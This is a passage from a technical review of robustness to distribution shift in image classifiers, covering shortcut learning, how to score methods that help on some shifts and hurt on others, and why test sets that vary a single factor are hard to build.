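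However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If only frequency mattered, the training should have helped. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of a photograph's content is in the low ones.

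The pattern may also vary between models. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

Real photographs would further test this account. A noise-trained network should do better than an ordinary one on grainy night photographs and worse on photographs taken in fog. If it did better on both, the account would need revising.

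### Resemblance between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose the broader explanation that an augmentation helps with corruptions it resembles. Researchers usually keep the test corruptions out of training, but similar transformations can remain. For example, overlaying slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an effect like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur, while augmentations that changed colours brought no gain.

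To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran pictures through a network before and after each change and recorded the average difference in its features. If f(a) is that difference for one randomly drawn augmentation a, and f(c) is the difference for a corruption c, the distance is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The distance between a corruption and the augmentations is based on the closest augmentation rather than the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, a network handled a type of noise well even when very little of its training data contained that noise. Across 512 combinations of simple augmentations, smaller distances went with lower error rates, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

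They then built a new test set from ten corruptions that were as unlike ImageNet-C as possible, adjusted so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation took off that network's error rate.

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
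| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian lost most of its gain on the new corruptions, while the broader methods generally kept more of theirs. The new corruptions were probably not harder in general, because five robust models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline.

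Mintun et al. suggest that resemblance could also explain why Hendrycks et al. and Taori et al. disagreed about natural shifts. Training on synthetically changed images would help when the natural change looks like the synthetic one, as real blur does. Mintun et al. did not test this on real photographs. A direct test would measure how far the synthetic images are from several natural test sets before training, use those distances to predict the order of the gains, and then check the prediction.

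Low resemblance between the training and test corruptions explains why a gain disappears, but frequency explains harm better. ANT, a method that trains on noise chosen to mislead the network, raised the error rate on a checkerboard corruption from 49.4% to 56.9%, whereas low resemblance alone would predict no change. Resemblance might still explain why fog noise failed, if networks represent noise with fog's frequencies differently from fog itself. Measuring that difference would settle the question.

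### Shortcuts that replace one another

A model may have several shortcuts available, but most methods for removing shortcuts were designed and tested with only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it, and the model has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car type in 95% of pictures (an alley for a sedan, say), and so does the object (a fire hydrant for a sedan, or a cow for a truck). Whether the background matches is independent of whether the object does, so both are misleading in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pictures, or about 20 of the 8,000 used for training.

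The table shows the difference between ID accuracy and accuracy when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong answer. Group DRO needs labels for the shortcuts it is meant to remove. EIIL estimates those labels from a model trained for only one or two passes through the data. CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another.

| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
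|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| EIIL, one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

With labels for one shortcut, Group DRO nearly removed the problem caused by that shortcut but more than doubled the problem caused by the other. EIIL switched from correcting for the background to correcting for the object after one more training pass, because an ordinary network learns the background first. After one pass, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, but after two passes both figures were about 71%.

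According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the test set has 500 pictures, so each column of the table is based on about 125. The large changes are well beyond chance, but the study also counts some very small ones as amplified shortcuts, including a widening of 0.7 points, which amounts to less than one picture.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. They created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation picture, which cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Even CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points when the pictures had the watermark.

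The evidence that shortcuts replace one another is weaker on ImageNet. Training on repainted pictures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures. Over all classes, the accuracy drop caused by the watermark grew by only half a point, from 25.4 to 25.9.

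### Why removing one shortcut can hurt

One possible explanation is that the model relies more on the second shortcut once it loses the first. Alavi shows that the explanation can be different, as a small linear example illustrates.

A classifier receives three numbers, which represent the car, the background and the object. In training, these are always 1, 2 and 2 for urban cars and −1, −2 and −2 for country cars. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every urban car a score of at least 1 and every country car a score of at most −1. These weights are 1/9, 2/9 and 2/9, because 1 × 1/9 + 2 × 2/9 + 2 × 2/9 = 1. A very heavy penalty on the object's weight then pushes it to zero. The weights on the car and the background rise to 1/5 and 2/5 so that the score still reaches 1.

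| | Without penalty | With penalty on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the car | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Weight on the background | 2/9 | 2/5 |
| Weight on the object | 2/9 | 0 |
| Score, background misleading | 1/9 (right) | −3/5 (wrong) |
| Score, object misleading | 1/9 (right) | 1 (right) |
| Score, both misleading | −7/9 (wrong) | −3/5 (wrong) |

The weights on the background and the car have both nearly doubled, but multiplying all the remaining weights by 9/5 can't change any answer. The model now gets the picture with the misleading background wrong because the object, which used to support the right answer, no longer counts. Alavi also analyses another form of training, logistic regression with unlimited data, in which the same harm can occur even though the remaining weights don't rise.

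Alavi calls a shortcut "covered" if training edits make it random, for example by swapping backgrounds. In the linear model, suppose the evidence for the right answer exceeds the evidence against it by M, and a shortcut that supports the right answer contributes s. Covering that shortcut turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when 0 < M ≤ s. In the example, M = 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 and s = 4, so the answer becomes wrong. Alavi also proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures. Covering only some shortcuts can therefore do harm on one shift while improving the worst case or leaving it unchanged.

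Group DRO did better than ERM on UrbanCars when both shortcuts were misleading, which fits this account. CutMix did worse in that setting, but the proof doesn't apply to it because it doesn't make either shortcut random.

Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

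If removing one shortcut lowers a model's accuracy on another shift, the model may have lost a cue that helped it there, or it may now rely more on the remaining shortcut. A test where both shortcuts mislead can help tell these apart. If the model only lost a helpful cue, its accuracy on this test should stay the same or rise. A fall would suggest that it now gives the remaining shortcut more weight relative to the object it has to recognise. Results in *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this may happen in some networks. The paper trained image models with backgrounds, watermarks or both as shortcuts. Models with both did better on shifted pictures than models with only the background, apparently because the watermark drew some reliance away from it. Removing only the watermark could therefore make such a model rely more on the background, which was the more harmful shortcut.

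Edits can also go wrong. An automatic editor may change the bird as well as the background, and a faulty check may accept the picture with its old label. Suppose the true feature agrees with the label with probability p, one uncovered shortcut agrees with probability ρ, and the two classes are equally common. For logistic regression, Alavi's limit on the share of faulty edits then simplifies to

δ* = (p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

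With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90, the limit on the share of faulty edits is 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. Above that limit, faulty edits make the true feature look less reliable than the shortcut. If every shortcut is covered, 0.5 replaces ρ and the limit rises to 50%.

On the bird photographs, with only the background covered, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were faulty. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10%. Correcting for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird lowers the predicted limit to 3%, which fits better, but Alavi made that correction after seeing the result.

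### Mild and severe versions of a shift

A method can fail even when only the strength of the shift changes. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to some handwritten digits and rotated others by up to 80 degrees. They trained networks on both ordinary and strongly altered digits, then tested them on the levels in between.

Training on strong noise also helped with milder noise. Training on large rotations did not always help with smaller ones, and at the smallest angles it could do worse than training on upright digits alone. A third dataset simulated photographs taken in poor light. Training on moderate darkness helped with milder darkness, but training on the most extreme darkness lowered accuracy on both milder darkness and normal pictures.

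One plausible reason is that heavy noise hides small details, so the network has to learn larger shapes, which are still visible under light noise. A network trained only on upright and steeply rotated digits can learn the two angles separately, without learning the angles between them. If this explanation is right, blur should behave like noise, because it also removes detail gradually. A gradual change of viewpoint should behave like rotation, with accuracy dipping between the trained angles.

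Robustness to a mild shift may not extend to a stronger one either. The researchers trained networks on clean and very lightly corrupted digits and selected those that did best at noise level 4. The table shows their accuracy at that level and the next.

| Method | Small network, level 4 | Small network, level 5 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 97.4% | 84.0% |
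| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 64.6% | 32.1% |
| SD | 81.7% | 57.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% |

SD, which discourages overconfident outputs, helped both networks. VREx helped the small network a lot but made the ResNet-50 much worse. Some of the drop between levels comes from choosing the networks by their level-4 scores, which favours networks that scored well by chance, but that is unlikely to explain a loss of 30 points.

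The effect of pretraining also depended on severity. Classifiers built on pretrained models did slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate rotations, but much better at large ones. A CLIP-based ResNet-50 did equally well on clean digits but fell more than 40 points behind at the first noise level.

### Combining methods

Combining methods that each address a different weakness might cover them all. This has worked fairly well for corrupted images. AutoAugment, which mixes many image operations, raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions in Yin and colleagues' test, including fog and contrast. They had removed its brightness and contrast operations, so the model had not trained on those corruptions directly.

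On ImageNet-R, using DeepAugment and AugMix together gave almost the sum of their separate gains. The combination also beat either method alone on Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, but it lowered the error rate on one of these corruptions, a pattern of dark sparkles, by only 2.4 points. Mintun and colleagues found that adding unrelated augmentations usually reduces performance only slightly, as long as a relevant one is also included.

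Combining fixes for shortcuts has been harder. Group DRO with labels for both shortcuts narrowed all the gaps on UrbanCars, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. On ImageNet, Li, Evtimov and colleagues trained a single final layer on pictures with altered textures, backgrounds and watermarks. This beat ordinary training on every shortcut measure but lost much of the benefit of the separate methods. For example, texture augmentation alone reduced the loss of accuracy on repainted pictures by 5.4 points, while the combined training reduced it by 2.6.

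The paper trains a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation, plus a classifier that estimates which kind of shift a picture contains and uses that estimate to weight the layers. This reduced the loss on repainted pictures by 8.4 points and beat the simple mixture on all the other measures except ImageNet-R. On UrbanCars, when both shortcuts were misleading, accuracy was 5.9 points below in-distribution accuracy, compared with 69.2 points below for standard training (ERM).

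The method requires developers to know which kinds of shortcut to expect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to use unknown ones. Alavi tested a case of this with eight artificial shortcuts. Covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

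## How to score a method that helps on some shifts only

A robustness method tested on several shifts often helps on some and hurts on others. To rank methods, a researcher has to summarize each method's results across the shifts, and the choice of summary can determine which method ranks first.

### Scoring rules

Let gₖ be a method's gain over the baseline on shift k, with the sign set so that a positive number always means an improvement. Let g_ID be its gain on ordinary (ID) data. With K shifts, the simplest rules are these:

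| Rule | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | (1/K) Σ gₖ | A large gain on one shift can hide a loss on another |
| Worst-case gain | smallest gₖ | All shifts but one drop out of the score |
| Win count | number of shifts with gₖ > 0 | A gain of 0.1 counts as much as a gain of 10 |
| Gap reduction | gₖ − g_ID | A loss of ID accuracy can look like an improvement |

Another approach is to discard only the dominated methods. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every shift and better on at least one. Choosing among the remaining, non-dominated methods requires deciding which shifts matter more.

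Researchers have long worried that a strong average can hide weak performance on minority groups or after a shift, a concern that *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) traces through the literature. Counting wins limits the influence of any single test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculated how much of a test suite someone would have to manipulate to change a ranking of language models. On its normalized measure, a ranking by average win rate was the hardest to change in both suites it examined. But win counts ignore the size of each difference, a weakness that also affected OoD-Bench's scores.

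For corrupted photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the mean corruption error (mCE). Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's. For corruption c at severities s = 1 to 5,

CE_c = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean pictures and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 20% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, but its relative corruption error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 100%. It is more accurate in fog, but fog raises both networks' error by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real networks, with almost no change in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

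Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, score the worst case instead. They tested models that forecast quantities such as air pollution and road traffic, and simulated eight sensor faults, including noise, drift and missing readings. Their main score is the largest ratio of error under a fault to error on clean data:

D = max over faults p of (error under p / clean error)

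They report D beside the clean error and the error under the worst fault, because a method can lower one of these while raising the others. RevIN, which rescales each stretch of input data, lowered the average clean error on the traffic data by 0.063 but raised D by 0.267 and the error under the worst fault by 0.071.

A method can improve the worst case and still do worse on another shift. Suppose noise multiplies a baseline's error by 3 and missing readings multiply it by 1.2, while for a new method these ratios are 2 and 1.8. D falls from 3 to 2, even though the new method handles missing readings worse than the baseline does. Reporting the smallest gain on any one fault, here 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, would reveal the loss.

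### Ranking four augmentations

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four kinds of data augmentation on ImageNet-R's artworks, the French shop fronts and the clothing pictures. The table shows each augmentation's gain over a plain ResNet-50. The first two columns are in percentage points of error, and the third is in points of mean average precision (mAP), averaged over the eight clothing shifts.

| Method | Artworks | French shops | Clothing | Mean gain | Worst-case gain | Wins |
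|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | +6.1 | −2.4 | +1.2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | 2 of 3 |
| AugMix | +5.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +2.8 | +1.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Style transfer | +5.4 | −2.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 | −2.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Speckle noise | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 | 2 of 3 |

AugMix has the best mean, the best worst case and the most wins. It also dominates speckle noise and the plain network. It doesn't dominate DeepAugment or style transfer, because both did better on artworks, and a study that tested only artworks would have ranked DeepAugment first.

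Without the French shops, style transfer has the highest mean gain, at 3.70, compared with 3.65 for DeepAugment and 3.60 for AugMix, even though it is not the best method on any of the three tests. These differences are far too small to matter in practice, but leaving out one test moves AugMix from a clear first place to third.

The mean gain also mixes units. An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, while mAP measures how well a model ranks pictures, so we have no reason to treat a point of one as equal to a point of the other. One remedy is to divide each gain by the baseline's distance from a perfect score. On average, AugMix then closes 5.0% of that distance, style transfer 2.8%, DeepAugment 2.7% and speckle noise 1.1%. AugMix still leads, which makes the result more credible. Win counts and dominance avoid the problem because they compare scores only within a test.

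Results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the tests. Counting every shop-front and clothing shift separately gives 13 tests, including the artworks. AugMix helps on 11 of them, makes no difference on small garments and hurts by 0.2 points on pictures with large zoom, so its worst-case gain falls from +1.3 to −0.2. DeepAugment helps on seven and hurts on six, including all four shop-front tests.

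### Correcting for ID performance

The next table shows how many points each method narrowed the gap between ID and OOD performance. A negative number means the gap widened.

| Method | Artworks | French shops | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | +5.7 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| AugMix | +4.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Style transfer | +6.4 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Speckle noise | +2.0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

All four methods now seem to help on French shops and hurt on clothing. DeepAugment raised the error rate on French shops by 2.4 points, and it narrowed the gap only because it raised the North American error rate by 3.3 points. On clothing, AugMix improved both scores, but the gap widened from 22.5 to 23.1 points because the ID score improved more.

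Subtracting the ID gain assumes that each extra ID point brings one extra OOD point. Effective robustness replaces this assumption with a line fitted to existing models. In the clothing comparison, a line fitted to the nine models has a slope of about 0.8, so AugMix's ID gain of 2.8 points predicts an OOD gain of about 2.2. AugMix gained about that much, so by this measure it neither helped nor harmed robustness. The line is only a rough guide because most of the nine models use the methods being tested.

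Relative losses can mislead in the same way. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* reanalyses published tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. A method called DrQ never lost more than about 58% of its training score, while every other method lost over 85% in at least one condition. But DrQ's training score was only 38, compared with 92 for another method, SRM. In three increasingly difficult kinds of weather, SRM scored 90, 63 and 45, and DrQ scored 32, 22 and 23. DrQ scored higher only on new road layouts, 16 to 13. *ControlledShifts* keeps its quality and stability scores separate for this reason.

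### Does any method help consistently?

Hendrycks and colleagues state in their abstract that "no evaluated method consistently improves robustness". Whether that is true depends first on how large an improvement must be to count. If any improvement in a dataset's overall score counts, AugMix is a counterexample. Besides the three gains in the ranking, it lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 65.3 and the error rate on real blurry photographs from 58.7% to 54.4%. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, the photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, from 2.2% to 3.8%. The larger network and pretraining also beat the baseline wherever the researchers tested them, but neither was tested on the shop fronts.

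If a method has to gain at least two points on every shift, AugMix fails on French shops. The results section has a more careful version of the claim, that "no method substantially raises performance across all shifts", which is easier to defend.

The score also depends on the baseline. On artworks, a plain ResNet-152 did 0.2 points better than the ResNet-50 with AugMix, and on clothing it did 0.2 points worse. A fair test of AugMix itself compares the same network with and without it, but a developer who could use the larger network might see little reason to add AugMix to the smaller one. AugMix's gain on clothing also disappears after correction for ID performance. The abstract's claim therefore holds if "consistently" means a large gain everywhere, or a gain beyond what ID performance predicts, but not if it means beating the same network without the method.

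### How much each shift should count

A plain mean gives every shift the same weight. A weighted mean, Σ wₖgₖ with weights that add up to 1, makes the choice of weights explicit. If a model will be used only on artworks and pictures of French shops, DeepAugment beats AugMix on average only when artworks make up more than 77% of the inputs. The actual share has to come from someone who knows where the model will be used, because a benchmark can't supply it. That person can also give more weight to errors that would do more harm.

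Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequencies, but their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally, and three of them are kinds of noise. Training a ResNet-50 with speckle noise lowered its mCE by 8.4 points, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from the three noise corruptions. Across all 15, training with speckle noise gives a slightly lower (better) mCE than training with style transfer, 68.3 against 69.3. Without the three noise corruptions, style transfer does better, with 69.9 against 72.8. Windmann and colleagues warn that their scores do not estimate how often faults occur in use.

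When nobody can estimate how often each shift will occur, the worst-case gain is a natural choice. If the measured gains are accurate, the average gain on any mixture of the tested shifts will be at least this large. This guarantee does not cover untested shifts.

### Tuning on the test shifts

A score also depends on how the researchers chose the method's settings. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, mainly chooses settings with data from the training domains. Like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, it warns against choosing them on the test domain, because this can leak information and make the results too optimistic. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends using the test domain as more realistic, because people are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the new setting.

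That fairly describes many deployments, but the result then applies only to users who have labelled data from the new setting. The baseline needs the same data and as many attempts, and the final score should come from examples that played no part in the choice.

If one model will have to handle all the shifts, the researcher should choose its settings once and use them for every test. Suppose a weak version of an augmentation gains 1 point on artworks and 4 on French shops, while a strong version gains 5 on artworks and loses 3 on French shops. A researcher who tunes separately for each test can report gains of 5 and 4, but no single model achieves both.

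Even when researchers choose settings without test data, their rule for choosing can be unreliable. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) contrasts two rules that use only training domains. One checks each setting on new examples from familiar domains, and the other leaves out a whole domain and checks the setting there. Leaving out a domain is closer to the real task, but Wiles and colleagues found no consistent advantage for validation on shifted data. It gave slightly better results on Camelyon17, while validation on ordinary in-distribution data gave slightly better results on iWildCam, and the relative performance of the methods stayed similar. Researchers should at least report which rule they used.

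Windmann and colleagues chose all settings on clean data. One of their methods trains on simulated faults, so they trained it on seven kinds that do not appear in the test. This method consistently reduced D on the traffic data, but on air pollution and wind power it reduced D in some training runs and increased it in others.

### What to do with a mixed result

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers prioritize new robustness methods, since nothing so far helps in all settings. A general method would be useful because developers often don't know which shift is coming. Jeon and colleagues found that, on average, gains mostly carried over between shifts, which gives this aim some support. In theory, no learning algorithm can be best on every conceivable problem, but real shifts are not arbitrary, so a method could still do well on most of them.

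Wiles and colleagues would rather use what is known about the expected shift than look for one algorithm that works on every shift. They write that "algorithms should be evaluated in the context for which we will use them". This is good advice for a hospital that is about to replace its scanners, but Wiles and colleagues found no way to choose a method in advance.

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, tried to learn which algorithm to use on a given dataset. They built many datasets with different mixtures of shifts, trained models on each with five algorithms, including ERM and Group DRO, and recorded the error on the worst-performing group. They then trained a second model to predict suitable algorithms from properties such as the dataset's size and the strength of each shift. On new datasets, its choices led to significantly lower error than always using the same algorithm. But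 Jiang and Teney expect this model to work only for shifts related to those it was trained on, and someone has to supply or estimate the strength of each shift.

Jiang and Teney count an algorithm as suitable if its error is within 5 percentage points of the best. By that standard, all four augmentations in the ranking above would be suitable on artworks and on French shops, so a threshold that filters out noise in one study can be too wide to distinguish between methods in another.

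A third position, from the reinforcement-learning taxonomy, is to limit the claim to the conditions tested. Researchers should state which part of the system changed, how and by how much it changed, and whether the change came before or during use. They should also report performance without the shift and the variation between runs. In one of the taxonomy's experiments, three standard learning algorithms had to reach a goal on a grid while one of five parts of the task changed. DQN adapted best to moving obstacles and new rewards, A2C to a new starting position, and PPO to altered observations and less precise action selection. A study of only one change would have favoured the algorithm that adapted best to it, although some of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

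Two shifts that change the same part can affect a method very differently, so naming that part is not enough. The taxonomy classes both weather and road layout in CARLA as changes to the starting conditions, but a method called SVEA scored about 8% above its training score in mildly altered weather and 96% below it on new road layouts.

The drawback of limiting claims in this way is that users still have to extrapolate, since nobody will use a model under exactly the tested conditions. An explanation of why the method worked gives them better grounds for extrapolating than a score alone. Even so, the rule is the right minimum for a published claim, whichever of the other two aims a researcher pursues. For AugMix on a ResNet-50, such a claim would be that it lowered the error rate by 5.0 points on artworks and by 1.3 points on French shop fronts, the latter being close to the margin of error.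 It also raised the average score on shifted clothing pictures by 2.2 points, about as much as would be expected from its ID gain.

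## Why test sets that vary one factor are hard to build

To state which condition a method was tested on, researchers need a test set in which only that condition changes. Few such test sets exist, because real pictures rarely differ in only one respect, and every way of producing pictures that do has its own problems.

### From a factor to a set of pictures

To build such a test set, someone first has to list the factors and record their values for every photograph. Most photographs on the web aren't labeled with the weather or the viewpoint, so people have to add those labels, and they can only label the factors they have thought of.

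Factors also change together. The French shop fronts differ from the training pictures in both their buildings and the language of their signs, so a classifier that had learned to read English signs might fail in France whatever the buildings looked like. Collecting more photographs can't separate the two causes, because few French streets have North American buildings. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, describe a similar problem with OOD-CV, the only set of real photographs they know of with accurate labels for individual weather conditions. They argue that its weather pictures also differ in image quality, size and noise, and that these differences cause part of the loss of accuracy.

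Some combinations of factors are rare or do not exist. For example, most animal species never visit most wildlife camera sites. If the builder leaves those combinations out of the test set, the location becomes a clue to the species. Filling the gaps with pictures from elsewhere also changes the camera and the scenery.

Each added factor also multiplies the number of combinations. Six factors with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, so a test set with 100 pictures of each would need 409,600 in total.

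Finally, the builder needs permission to keep the pictures. The shop-front data has a 30-day limit, so later researchers probably can't test a new method on exactly the same pictures used for the published scores.

### How copying ImageNet added a hidden factor

Recht and colleagues wanted to change as little as possible when they built ImageNetV2, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to a step that was supposed to keep the two sets alike. It worked as follows:

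1. ImageNet's makers showed each candidate picture to several paid annotators and kept those that a convincing majority accepted as showing the class. The share of annotators who accept a picture is its selection frequency. Models tend to do better on pictures with a high selection frequency.
2. Recht and colleagues gathered new candidates from the photo website Flickr and had annotators rate them alongside some of the original pictures. They then chose new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish had a frequency between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish would come from that range.
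3. They had about ten annotators per picture, which gives only a rough measurement. A picture that 70% of all annotators would accept might easily get nine votes out of ten, or five.
4. The Flickr candidates probably had lower selection frequencies in general, because nobody had filtered them yet. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore often a harder picture whose score had come out too high. An ImageNet picture with the same score was more often an easy one whose score had come out too low.

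Matching the measured frequencies therefore left the new pictures harder than the old ones. If s is a picture's true selection frequency and ŝ the measured one, Bayes' rule gives

p(s | ŝ) ∝ p(s) × p(ŝ | s)

The last term, the measurement error, is the same for both sources. The term p(s), the spread of true frequencies, is not.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of two-headed ones. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads each time. Those coins will have the same record as the two-headed ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

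They also give a simple model of the bias, in which the new set is a mixture of the intended pictures and unfiltered candidates. With n annotators per picture, the intended share is n / (n + α + β), where α and β describe the spread of true frequencies among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the intended share would be 71% with ten annotators and 91% with forty.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture in both sets to 40 new annotators. Recht and colleagues had measured an average selection frequency of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the new set. The new averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, which put the new set 4.5 points below ImageNet instead of slightly above it. Both averages probably rose because Engstrom and colleagues accepted only annotators with good records. But the original data also fit the explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching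 with five of the original annotators per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated what the drop would be if the true frequencies matched. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty annotators still contain some error, and a standard statistical correction for it reduced the drop to 4.6. A fuller model of the annotators' votes gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, selection bias accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

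The remaining 3.6 points may include more bias of the same sort. Two groups of annotators, working years apart, approved the original pictures, but only the second group approved the new ones, and the two groups may have understood the classes differently. The correction also weakens one argument against the idea that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set. Before the correction, each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new set, so later models lost less accuracy. After it, the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer have a clear advantage, though they still show no sign of extra tuning.

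Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues offer another explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024). Many pictures show several objects, but the standard score counts only one label as correct. By their count, about 48% of the pictures in ImageNetV2 have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in the original set. When they accepted any valid label, the scores of 315 models dropped by 0 to 11 points instead of 6 to 14, and 78 of those models lost less than one point.

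However, different teams had relabelled the two sets. An earlier study checked 1,000 pictures from each and found multiple labels in 34.4% of the new pictures and 30.0% of the old ones. Much of the larger difference may therefore come from how the teams labelled. The two explanations may overlap, since annotators could be less willing to accept a picture in which the named object is one of several.

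The original ImageNet is also a filtered collection. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) compares it with a large collection of web images and argues that how people build a dataset can move it away from the natural range of images.

### Where controlled pictures come from

Dünkel and colleagues compare the usual sources of test pictures on three properties.

| Source | Realistic | Easy to extend to more classes and shifts | Adjustable strength |
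|---|---|---|---|
| People collect photographs | Yes | No | No |
| A program applies simple corruptions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program renders 3D models | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model generates pictures from text | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison leaves out whether a source can change one factor and nothing else.

The easiest approach is to split existing data by a recorded property, as with the shop fronts and clothing pictures, or by a computed one. To test road layout, *ControlledShifts* turns each road map into a network of points and links, groups similar networks, and holds out the most distinct groups. All the scenes come from the same source, which rules out many accidental differences. But one of its examples of an unfamiliar layout is a fast, straight road with few crossings, so speed probably changes along with layout. Splitting also can't produce combinations missing from the original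 data.

Staged photography can break the usual link between an object and its surroundings. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects at home, in assigned rooms and from assigned angles, so a frying pan might appear on a bed. But the room, the object's position and the viewpoint all differ from ImageNet at once, so a lower score on ObjectNet doesn't show which change caused the drop. People also can't stage photographs of some subjects, such as volcanoes or wild elephants.

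The builder of a rendered test set controls every factor directly, so dSprites and Shapes3D can include every combination of their factors, though they show only simple shapes. PUG, a more recent collection, aims for photographic realism with the same kind of control. But Dünkel and colleagues point out that rendering requires a 3D model for every class and that some conditions, such as snow, are very hard to render.

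Image generators don't require 3D models. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used one to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, from descriptions that also varied the dog's fur and pose and the time of day. The pictures didn't always match the descriptions, and some had no dog, so the researchers had a second model caption each picture and kept only those whose captions contained important words such as "dog". This removes empty landscapes but doesn't ensure that the dog is the right breed.

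Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, control the size of a shift rather than its content. Their generator turns a long list of random numbers into a picture. They generate training pictures from one region of the space of possible lists and test pictures from a region that only partly overlaps it. The intensity of the shift is

I = 1 − (size of the overlap) / (size of the test region)

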